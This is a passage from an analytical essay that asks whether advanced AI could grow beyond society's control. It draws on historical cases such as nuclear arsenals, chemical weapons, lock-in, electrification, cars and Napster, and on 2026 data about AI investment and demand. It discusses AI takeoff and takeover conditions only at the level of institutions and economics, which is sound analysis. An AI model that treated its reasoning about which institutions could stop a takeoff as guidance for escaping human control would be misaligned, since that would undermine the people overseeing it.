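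American leaders were also unwilling to use the bomb for conquest. A few prominent people, including von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. President Truman rejected preventive war, and most Americans did not want to start another war so soon after winning one. The American monopoly therefore shows that a weapon can be terrifying without giving its owner the means or the wish to rule. It does not show that a technical lead can never bring domination, because a government with thousands of bombs and no scruples might have got much further.

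The Americans also misjudged how much time they had. Days before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Spies inside the American project had helped the Soviet Union catch up faster. A country that believes it has years to turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage could make the same mistake.

### Arsenals that people feared

After the monopoly ended, the US stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the world total peaked at around 70,000 in 1986. Many people were frightened the whole time. In June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York against the arms race. That November, nine states held referendums on a nuclear weapons freeze, and voters in eight of them supported it.

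These nuclear arsenals kept growing even though no factory or hospital needed the 20,000th warhead and stopping would have saved money. That is a problem for the forum comparison of fossil fuels with genetically modified crops, which suggests that a feared technology keeps growing only if the economy depends on it. By that reasoning, the arsenals should have stalled as the crops did. The person who made the comparison acknowledged that nuclear weapons don't quite fit.

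Generals, weapons laboratories, contractors and a majority in Congress supported the American nuclear arsenal. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study from the Brookings Institution, put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. That is deep institutional support, so the arsenals are consistent with the claim that a dangerous technology needs either force or support. They do contradict the looser claim that such a technology can't grow against society's will, if "society" means the public. Much of the support also came from fear of the other side's weapons, so a technology can gain backing at home because it is deadly in a rival's hands.

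The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described this kind of race with a simple equation. If x is one country's stock of arms and y is its rival's, then

x′ = k·y − a·x + g

Here x′ is the rate at which the first country adds arms, k measures how strongly it reacts to its rival, a measures how much cost and opposition at home hold it back, and g covers any other reason to arm. If both countries behave identically, their arsenals level off at g/(a − k) when a is larger than k, and otherwise grow without limit. Suppose g is 100 warheads a year, a is 0.3 and k is 0.2. Each country ends up with 1,000 warheads, and protests that raise a to 0.4 halve that to 500. If the two countries fear each other more, so that k is 0.35, their arsenals grow without limit when a is 0.3, but level off at 2,000 warheads each if protests raise a to 0.4.

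In this model public fear reduces the arsenal, but the result depends on whether people fear the weapons more than governments fear the rival. In the actual arms race, however, the American stockpile began to shrink after 1967 while the Soviet one kept growing for almost twenty years, so neither side was simply reacting to the other's total. Public worry about fallout also helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, although testing continued underground.

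By 2025 the number of nuclear warheads in the world had fallen to about 12,200, mostly because the Cold War ended and the two largest nuclear powers agreed to cuts that each could verify. The race was also containable because extra warheads add little once a country can destroy its enemy's cities. Improvements in AI may stay useful for longer, if each one helps generals find submarines or plan a campaign better than before.

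### Weapons that states gave up

Chemical weapons had a very different history. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, and both sides used gas for the rest of the First World War. A 1925 treaty banned its use in war, and another, in force since 1997, also bans possession. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, completing the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that governments had declared. Countries formally gave up biological weapons sooner. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and most countries then signed a treaty against them, though the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

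A common explanation is that these weapons were not very useful. Gas killed around 90,000 people in the First World War, about 1% of the military dead. It drifted with the wind, masks gave good protection, and an army that used it had to fight in masks too. Germs act slowly and may spread to the attacker's own side. If that explanation is right, governments gave up weapons they hardly wanted, which is poor evidence that they would give up one that wins wars.

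The explanation fits gas better than germs, but it is incomplete for both. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents extensively against Iran in the 1980s, with considerable success against troops who lacked good protection. It also killed up to 5,000 people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. American tests in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a single aircraft could spread a biological agent over more than 2,000 square kilometres. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Nixon's government, argued that the United States should give up biological weapons because they could give countries that could not afford nuclear weapons a cheap means of mass killing.

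Fear of retaliation also discouraged the use of chemical weapons. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents that the Allies had not developed, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. The political scientist Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), thinks that neither usefulness nor deterrence fully explains why armies held back, and gives more weight to the moral stigma attached to poison. That stigma has been weakest where the victims could not retaliate. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, and Japan used gas and germs in China.

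Usefulness was probably the most important factor, since the major powers kept nuclear weapons, which are at least as cruel, but gave up the weapons they could replace. AI looks more like nuclear weapons than gas in this respect, because armies want it for many jobs. Unlike nerve gas, it also has civilian uses. Governments might still ban particular weapons, such as AI-designed germs, for the reason Meselson gave.

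### Money and organisation

Inventing a weapon is seldom enough to win with it. In 1870 France went to war against Prussia with an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, which it had kept so secret that few soldiers knew how to use it. Crews fired it from long range, as if it were a cannon, and it made little difference. In 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, many of them with thicker armour and bigger guns. But nearly all German tanks had radios and they fought together in large divisions, and France fell in six weeks.

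Michael Horowitz built his adoption-capacity theory around such cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory says that whether a country or group adopts a military innovation depends on its money and its "organisational capital", Horowitz's term for an armed force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. He expects more organisational capital in forces that spend heavily on experiments, define their purpose broadly and are young enough not to be set in their habits.

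Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918 and had the world's leading navy. But its admirals saw carriers mainly as support for battleships, and the air force controlled their aircraft for most of the next twenty years. Japan and the United States learned to use carriers as their main striking force, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six of them in December 1941. Nuclear weapons are also very expensive. The American bomb project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. But they require less reorganisation, since existing air forces could drop the first ones from bombers they already flew. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that rich states will get them and that a military's age will matter less.

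In both cases the weapon needed years of support from a treasury and an armed service before it could overpower anyone. If that were always true, the argument about AI would have one basic requirement, institutional support, instead of two.

One of Horowitz's cases, suicide bombing, is an exception to the need for money. It is very cheap, but a group has to recruit and train people for a single attack and justify their deaths to its supporters. Older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while several newer ones did. Suicide bombing can work even against a much richer opponent. In October 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and within months the United States had pulled its marines out of Lebanon. The bombers had help from Iran but far fewer resources than the United States. However, they forced a withdrawal from a place that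 mattered little to most Americans, and the same method would not have given them control of an American factory or power station.

The theory may fit AI less well than it fits carriers, because the organisations Horowitz studied are made up of people. A navy takes a generation to produce admirals who grew up with aircraft, and officers who stand to lose their commands resist the change. An AI system that had mastered a new way of fighting could be copied onto every machine that needed it, and the copies would have no careers to protect. But it would still need the machines, and a group without the backing of an army or a treasury would probably be limited to weapons as cheap as a truck bomb or a computer virus.

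## How past technologies became too embedded to remove

Technologies seldom start with deep institutional support. Americans owned about 8,000 cars in 1900, and losing them all would have inconvenienced only a few rich enthusiasts. By 1930 they owned about 23 million, and oil companies, road builders and suburban homeowners depended on them. AI would probably have to become similarly embedded to win deep institutional support.

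### Lock-in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. If slightly more happen to keep left, the left becomes safer, so others choose it too, until everyone drives there. Arthur calls this increasing returns, because each user makes the choice more valuable to the next. The winning side need not be the better one, but the island is locked in to it because no driver gains by switching alone.

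In Arthur's model, two kinds of buyer, equally common, arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One kind naturally prefers A. To that buyer, A is worth a + r·n(A), where n(A) is the number of people who already have it and r is the value that each of them adds. B is worth b + r·n(B), with b smaller than a. The buyer abandons A for B once

n(B) − n(A) > (a − b) / r

Suppose buyers who naturally prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, and each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once B is more than 20 users ahead, even these buyers choose B. If the other buyers value B at 10 and A at 8, nobody can tell beforehand which technology will win, but one of them gains such a lead after about 440 purchases on average and then wins every later customer.

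In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo the result. With the same numbers, if B leads by 30 users, a subsidy of just over 1 would win back the people who prefer A. If B leads by 1,000, the subsidy would have to exceed 98, almost ten times what A was worth to them on its own.

The standard historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the keyboard's inventor arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. The United States had only about 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs that did not jam soon appeared. One had a more sensible keyboard, with ten letters in the main row that could spell over 70% of English words. But touch typing, which arrived late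 in that decade, had begun on QWERTY. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

Critics doubt that QWERTY was a mistake. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that the layout solved the problems of its time very efficiently. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, lock-in, as economists use the term, requires a better alternative that people know about and could adopt at modest cost. David cites US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reported that the rival keyboard's inventor had probably helped run the experiments.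 This dispute hardly matters for the support condition, because society may be unable to give up a technology even if it was the best choice all along.

A locked-in technology is harder for individual customers to replace than for a government. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, but parliament decided to switch, and the whole country changed sides overnight in September 1967. Companies can sometimes coordinate a change too. The encyclopedia article *path dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of its neighbours use it. In 1886 the railways of the American South agreed to match the North's gauge, and within two days workers moved one rail on some 11,500 miles of track.

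Lock-in can also prevent improvement, as it did when typists ignored newer keyboards. Lock-in would therefore help a takeoff only if institutions were locked in to something that stayed the same while the AI behind it changed. For example, an office that connects its accounts to an AI company's service may receive each new model without choosing it.

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes described a stronger form of dependence, which he called technological momentum. Society can shape a young technical system fairly easily. As the system grows, it acquires factories, debts, specialised engineers and schools that train more of them, and these people and organisations start to shape society.

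In a 1969 article, Hughes gave the example of the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, the company BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure, and during the war it built huge plants to supply explosives. After the war, it still had the expensive equipment and engineers who knew how to adapt it. They used high pressure to make methanol from 1923 and, after BASF merged into the conglomerate IG Farben, to make petrol from coal. When the price of oil collapsed in the Depression, the synthetic petrol cost far more than imports. IG Farben had already invested too much to give up willingly, and in December 1933 it signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed its price and sales. Hughes thought the company's commitment to this technology helped draw it towards the Nazis.

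Momentum is closer than lock-in to what a takeoff needs, because it creates pressure for growth. Engineers want another project, and lenders want sales to grow so that they are repaid. But by itself, IG Farben's momentum could only make the company desperate for support. The government still had to agree to provide it, and did so because it wanted fuel that an enemy could not blockade. American reactor builders also had federal backing and trained engineers, but they still stopped getting orders.

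### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology easily while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that control has become slow and expensive.

Suppose a technology will do harm worth 100. In its first year people think the harm is 2% likely, and removing the technology would cost 5. The expected benefit of removal is only 2, so they leave it alone. Ten years later they think the harm is 50% likely, but removal costs 80. After twenty years they are certain, and removal costs 150. Removal never looks worthwhile, although in hindsight spending 5 in the first year would have avoided harm worth 100.

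Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Oil companies began selling it in 1923 because lead made engines run more smoothly. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes would harm the public. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925, but a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed the next year. People had a serious warning while the product was still easy to remove, but the evidence was disputed, and the industry paid for most of the research for decades afterwards.

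The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to control other pollutants. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Countries could remove the lead because drivers needed the petrol, not the lead in it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can reverse, with small units, short construction times and working alternatives. An institution that followed this advice would keep staff who could do the work without AI, even though they would seem like a waste of money in years when nothing went wrong.

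### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Electricity took a long time to become indispensable even though hardly anyone wanted to ban it from factories. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

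The benefits came even later. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

Much of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had a single huge engine that drove belts throughout the building, so its owner stacked the floors around it, as History News Network describes. Owners who bought electric motors usually had each one turn a shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" kept the old layout, and the savings were too small to justify scrapping a sound building.

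The large savings required "unit drive", which gives each machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines on one floor in the order the work required, and alter one department without stopping the others. They did not build many such factories until the 1920s, when investment was high. Electricity had also become much cheaper from about 1914, as big regional power stations replaced the factories' own generators. This change was partly political, because utilities had largely moved from control by individual towns to state regulation, which made it easier to raise money for regional networks.

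David and Wright attribute the faster productivity growth to higher wages as well as electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully, kept workers longer and had more reason to use each of them well. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a general cause, but that could be wages, electricity or both, since each affected industry broadly. Other technologies may also raise productivity sooner than electricity did. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, finds that computers were already making a fairly large contribution to American growth before 1995, when many economists were asking why they could not see one.

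The factory owners who delayed switching to electricity were waiting for their old equipment to wear out, not resisting the new technology. Someone who treats every delay in using AI as resistance will therefore overestimate how ready society is to stop it. Once the owners had switched, they could not easily go back, because the new single-storey factories had no steam engine and many of their walls were too light to carry the old overhead shafts.

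### How the motor car changed its surroundings

Cars, unlike factory motors, faced hostility. A British law of 1865, written for steam vehicles, limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament largely lifted these restrictions in 1896. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900, and its voters upheld the ban repeatedly before ending it in 1925. In the United States, motor accidents killed more than 200,000 people in the 1920s. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to fit every car in the city with a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. The historian Peter Norton describes how carmakers and dealers campaigned against the proposal, which voters rejected by a wide margin.

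It was not obvious at first which kind of car would win. Arthur notes that steam, electric and petrol engines competed in the 1890s, and that dozens of types of steam car still existed in 1904. But each petrol car sold gave someone a reason to open a filling station or learn to repair petrol engines, which made the next petrol car more useful.

Laws changed to suit the car as well. In the 1920s American cities, strongly encouraged by motoring groups, adopted jaywalking rules that made pedestrians responsible for keeping out of the way. Oregon introduced a petrol tax to pay for roads in 1919, and within ten years every state had one. More driving paid for more roads, which encouraged more driving. In 1956 Congress agreed to pay 90% of the cost of a 41,000-mile motorway network. Cities required new buildings to have parking spaces, and developers built suburbs where people could hardly shop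 or get to work without a car.

The oil embargo of October 1973 gave Americans a strong reason to drive less. Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour and then fuel-economy standards for new cars. It made no serious attempt to reduce the number of vehicles, which rose by about 30 million between 1973 and 1980.

Governments forced manufacturers to fit seat belts and catalytic converters long after they had lost any realistic chance of removing cars, and they might keep similar control over the design of AI. But the seat belt requirements came after decades of deaths, and this kind of gradual correction works only if the early accidents are small enough to survive.

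### Technologies that spread without permission

People drove cars before there were motorways or petrol taxes, so a technology can start to spread without deep institutional support. Online file sharing is a harder test, because some of the institutions it affected tried to destroy it. In 1999 Shawn Fanning, an 18-year-old who had just left university, released Napster, which let people copy music from one another's computers without paying. Record companies sued within months, but by February 2001 about 26 million people were using Napster. A court order shut it down that July.

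A court could shut Napster down because it kept a central list of who had which songs. Some later programs had no such list, and closing one company did not stop people from using them. From 2003, American record companies took legal action against about 35,000 people, but file sharing continued. Annual revenue from recorded music in the United States fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014.

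The record companies survived, however. Apple opened its online music shop in 2003 and Spotify launched in 2008, both with licences from the record companies, and most listeners came to prefer a cheap legal service to a free illegal one. By 2023 streaming brought in more than four-fifths of American industry revenue. Users had forced a change that the companies fought, but the companies then took over much of the resulting business. File sharing also had some quiet institutional help all along, since internet providers sold faster connections to the people copying music.

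Uber used its customers more deliberately. It began operating in San Francisco in 2010 and soon received an order to stop because it had no taxi licence. It carried on, and in 2013 California created a new legal category for such services. When New York's mayor proposed to limit its growth in 2015, Uber urged its passengers to complain, and the city dropped the plan. Three years later the city imposed a limit. Uber's popularity had given it time to become harder to remove, but the city could still restrict it.

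AI applications could spread in the same way, with employees using them before their managers agree. Frontier models are different because, while one teenager could write Napster, the largest AI laboratories need billions of dollars to train their next model. Investors and chipmakers therefore have to support these laboratories long before the public has a say.

### Speed limits on AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take decades to have its full effect. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

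Suppose invention, product development, adoption and reorganisation take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years, or 30 in total. If AI made the first two stages ten times faster, the total would fall to 25.5 years. If it also halved the time for adoption and reorganisation, the total would be 13 years. Most of the reduction would come from these last two stages, which depend least on how clever the AI is.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI most where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting which defendants will commit crimes. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, because simple methods are easier to check. They also describe a tool from the American company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases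 in hospitals. It had learned to use the fact that a doctor had prescribed antibiotics as one of its clues, but by then the doctor already suspected an infection.

Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so an AI may have to learn much of a job inside each firm. Experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policies, take time no matter how quickly someone can analyse the results. And automating part of a job can leave people as busy as before. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It also employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

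The 69-year gap between two expert forecasts about AI is better evidence of how question wording affects answers than of how long AI would take to spread. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a large survey of AI researchers whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say the later milestone also requires economic deployment. However, the survey question was when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, and respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

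The argument for slow diffusion excludes military AI, as its authors state, so it has little bearing on the deadliness condition. It is also partly a recommendation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems themselves. A government could choose to remove some of these limits.

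### Diffusion and national power

Governments may want to remove those limits because they fear falling behind. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that nations gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely, regardless of who invented it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide credits Ding as an influence.

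Ding compares this with the more common view that a country rises by dominating the most advanced new industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools through American manufacturing and to colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in several branches of electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, though many people expected it to. Ding says one reason was that American firms in many industries used computers more widely.

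Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, which is a small sample, and countries differ in many other ways. But if governments believe it, rivalry will push them to put AI into schools, factories and ministries, which creates the sort of dependence that the support condition describes. They would do this for economic growth, without wanting a takeoff. The theory would be less useful in an intelligence explosion lasting months, because the leading laboratory's country might gain a decisive advantage before anyone had trained the engineers.

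### AI inside institutions

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi think the debate over speed leaves out what happens when AI enters an organisation. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. All of these work by simplifying. A price or a census category leaves out most of what is true about a thing or a person, which allows millions of strangers to deal with one another. A language model similarly simplifies an enormous body of text.

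Farrell and Shalizi ask which information such a system discards and who gains from the loss. They borrow an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades. This made trade much easier because buyers did not have to inspect every load. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and they kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the grading looked like a technical matter.

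People whom an AI system treats badly may face the same difficulty. This makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because the harm may never become clear enough for people to organise against it. Farrell and Shalizi also expect AI to cause more conflict inside bureaucracies. An agency has to balance aims such as speed and fairness, which can't be measured on the same scale, and better predictions don't determine how much of one to give up for the other. Farrell and Shalizi therefore consider it implausible that AI will replace bureaucracies wholesale.

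Farrell's earlier essay, *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), says that technologies spread slowly because they require social change and people fight over who will benefit. On that view, institutions are unlikely to support AI all at once. A tax office might depend on it completely while the courts still refuse to use it, and a forecaster would have to work out which of these institutions could stop a takeoff.

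### Reasons to expect faster change

AI has spread faster than some earlier technologies by simple counts. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas 20% had used a personal computer after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that most people used AI only occasionally. In August 2024, AI use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. In their guide, they add that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

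Those figures are from 2024 and 2025, and people now use AI much more. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also argues that smartphones and search engines are better comparisons than personal computers, and that they spread within years. It adds that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own software. But the support condition depends on what would fail if the AI stopped, and neither side's figures measure that. For example, a million people who chat with an AI every evening could give it up more easily than one airline that uses it to schedule crews.

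A stronger reply is that AI can help to install itself. A dynamo could not redesign a factory, but an AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, test the result and train the staff. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. Such abilities could greatly shorten the technical part of reorganisation, but they would do less about a union agreement, a lawsuit or a law that requires a doctor's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks, and argue that AI cannot remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

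A takeoff might also not require adoption across the whole economy. *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement to whether advanced AI can emerge inside a research laboratory or requires feedback from people who use it outside one. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, assumes that a laboratory is enough. If so, only the laboratories need to adopt AI.

Electrification gives this view some support. Factories took forty years to electrify, but street railways took little more than a decade. About 15% of American street railway track was electric in 1890, and 97% was by 1902. The companies were replacing horses, which were expensive to feed and often ill, and they didn't have to rebuild the city. A technology can therefore take over one eager industry long before it changes the rest. AI laboratories are at least as eager as the street railway companies were, and they already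 employ people who know how to use AI.

Physical growth would need more cooperation, though perhaps only in some places. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (2025) summarises a debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In that scenario, profit and rivalry with each other lead the American and Chinese governments to set up special economic zones where AI and robots can expand without the usual rules. Such zones would avoid many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and most of the public would have no say in creating them. But a government would still have to set them up, exempt them from ordinary law and keep out anyone who wanted to close them.

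## How deeply institutions support AI in late 2026

Few institutions have yet had a strong reason to give up AI, so the best evidence of deep support is usually what they would lose by withdrawing. The depth of support varies greatly between the investors who pay for AI, the firms that use it, governments and the public.

### Investors

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle made capital investments of $560 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026). They spent $230 billion of that in the third quarter, almost four times as much as two years earlier. By the end of July, big technology companies had put more than $1 trillion into AI infrastructure, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026).

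The same five companies have promised to spend far more. In late October, Bloomberg used company filings to put their total commitments at more than $3 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the same figures, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta's is more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not started yet, some with payments spread over as long as 30 years. The total also includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and the content that Alphabet and Amazon license.

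Contracts like these make withdrawing expensive. If Meta lost interest in AI, it would still owe the rent, and it would have a strong reason to look for customers or government help, as IG Farben did with its synthetic petrol. But a lease commits a company only to a building. If chips last five years, the building would need six sets over a 30-year lease, and Meta could choose not to buy the second set, or could fill the building with ordinary computers instead.

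Some of these companies are also spending more cash than they bring in. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow again until 2028. The more these companies rely on outside money, the more easily lenders and shareholders could slow them down.

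Shareholders have so far been eager to invest. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The shares rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The buyers got almost no control, because under the structure in Anthropic's October 26 filing, a trust elects most of the board and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. A shareholder who wants Anthropic to slow down can sell, but someone else would then own the shares, and the sale would hurt Anthropic mainly by making its next fundraising round more expensive.

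### Quiggin's knife-edge

Investors will keep paying only while they expect a return, and the economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, doubts that one will come. The post, dated November 29, asks whether demand for computation will grow fast enough to produce the revenue that the data-centre builders expect. AI companies measure and bill for text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tokens are getting much cheaper. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity ε stays constant and the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, then

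quantity is multiplied by p^(−ε), and spending by p^(1−ε)

Suppose that AI accounts for 1% of the economy, that total income does not change, and that the price of a token falls tenfold three times.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought after one tenfold price cut | Spending after one cut | AI's share of the economy after three cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as many | 0.63 times as much | 0.25% |
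| 1.0 | 10 times as many | unchanged | 1% |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | 1.6 times as much | 4% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much | 32% |

Small differences in elasticity therefore lead to completely different economies. Quiggin first made this argument in *Elasticity and progress* (2005), where he wrote that if the elasticity is below one, computation ends up effectively free but is no longer an important source of progress. A few months later, writing as John Q in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he called the situation a knife-edge because computing's share of the economy stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one. He also suggested that the elasticity might stay near one because other problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement takes several times as much computation as the last.

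A steady share would hurt anyone who has already invested in the expectation of growth. If tokens become ten times cheaper and customers buy ten times as many, the sellers' revenue is unchanged, but $3 trillion of leases and equipment must still be paid for. Quiggin accepts that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents were built. Otherwise, he expects it to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave many others largely unaffected. Most of the money invested in data centres would then be lost, and construction would stop abruptly. He finds this outcome "a bit more plausible" at present, but says nobody can be sure.

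Recent figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many models, give him some support. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, paid token use rose 44-fold, spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price fell 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). But OpenRouter's measure of elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, customers bought 39% more tokens but spent about the same.

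Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, the post that Quiggin links to, goes too far in describing the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero. If it were zero, people would buy no more tokens when prices fell, so spending would fall as fast as prices. Flat spending means an elasticity of about one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, similarly estimated short-run elasticities just above one. For older kinds of cloud computing, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites one estimate of 1.2, from 2013 data, and a more recent one of about 0.5.

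Dubach explains how an elasticity of one could arise. A bank has approved $2 million to review contracts with AI, and the price of tokens then falls tenfold. The bank can now review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but the head of operations would struggle to persuade the finance department to increase the budget for a product that has become cheaper. The bank spends $2 million again, and the seller can truthfully report that use has grown tenfold even though the bank is spending no more than before.

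### The case for continued growth

Customers also buy more tokens because the models improve, so comparing only prices and quantities overstates the effect of price cuts. In the latest OpenRouter comparison, customers got 39% more tokens for the same money, which implies that the average price fell by about 28%. If better models would have raised use by 20% at the old price, the price cut accounts for a rise of only 16%, and the true elasticity is about 0.45. Investors are paid out of total spending, whatever the reason for it, so an industry with an elasticity below one can still grow quickly if its product keeps getting much better.

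Spending did grow quickly over a longer period. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) uses data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks what its customers buy. Between January 2025 and November 2026, those customers' token use rose 85-fold and their AI spending 29-fold. Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Rents for AI chips at specialist cloud companies also rose by 48% in a year, which would be unlikely if those companies had more chips than they could rent out. Tunguz is a venture capitalist with an interest in the boom, but that interest doesn't easily explain the rise in rents. According to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*, Amazon's chief executive said in July that even $220 billion of spending this year would leave the company short of capacity.

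Customers are also paying more for the best models, even as the price of a token falls. Dubach cites research that found the cost of running frontier models on standard tests rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Models that anyone can download handle 19% of the tokens companies use but account for only 4% of the spending. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit, since more computation keeps producing better answers. But buyers will stop paying when a better answer isn't worth the extra cost. Few people would pay $1,000 for a better holiday plan, though a hospital might pay that for a better diagnosis.

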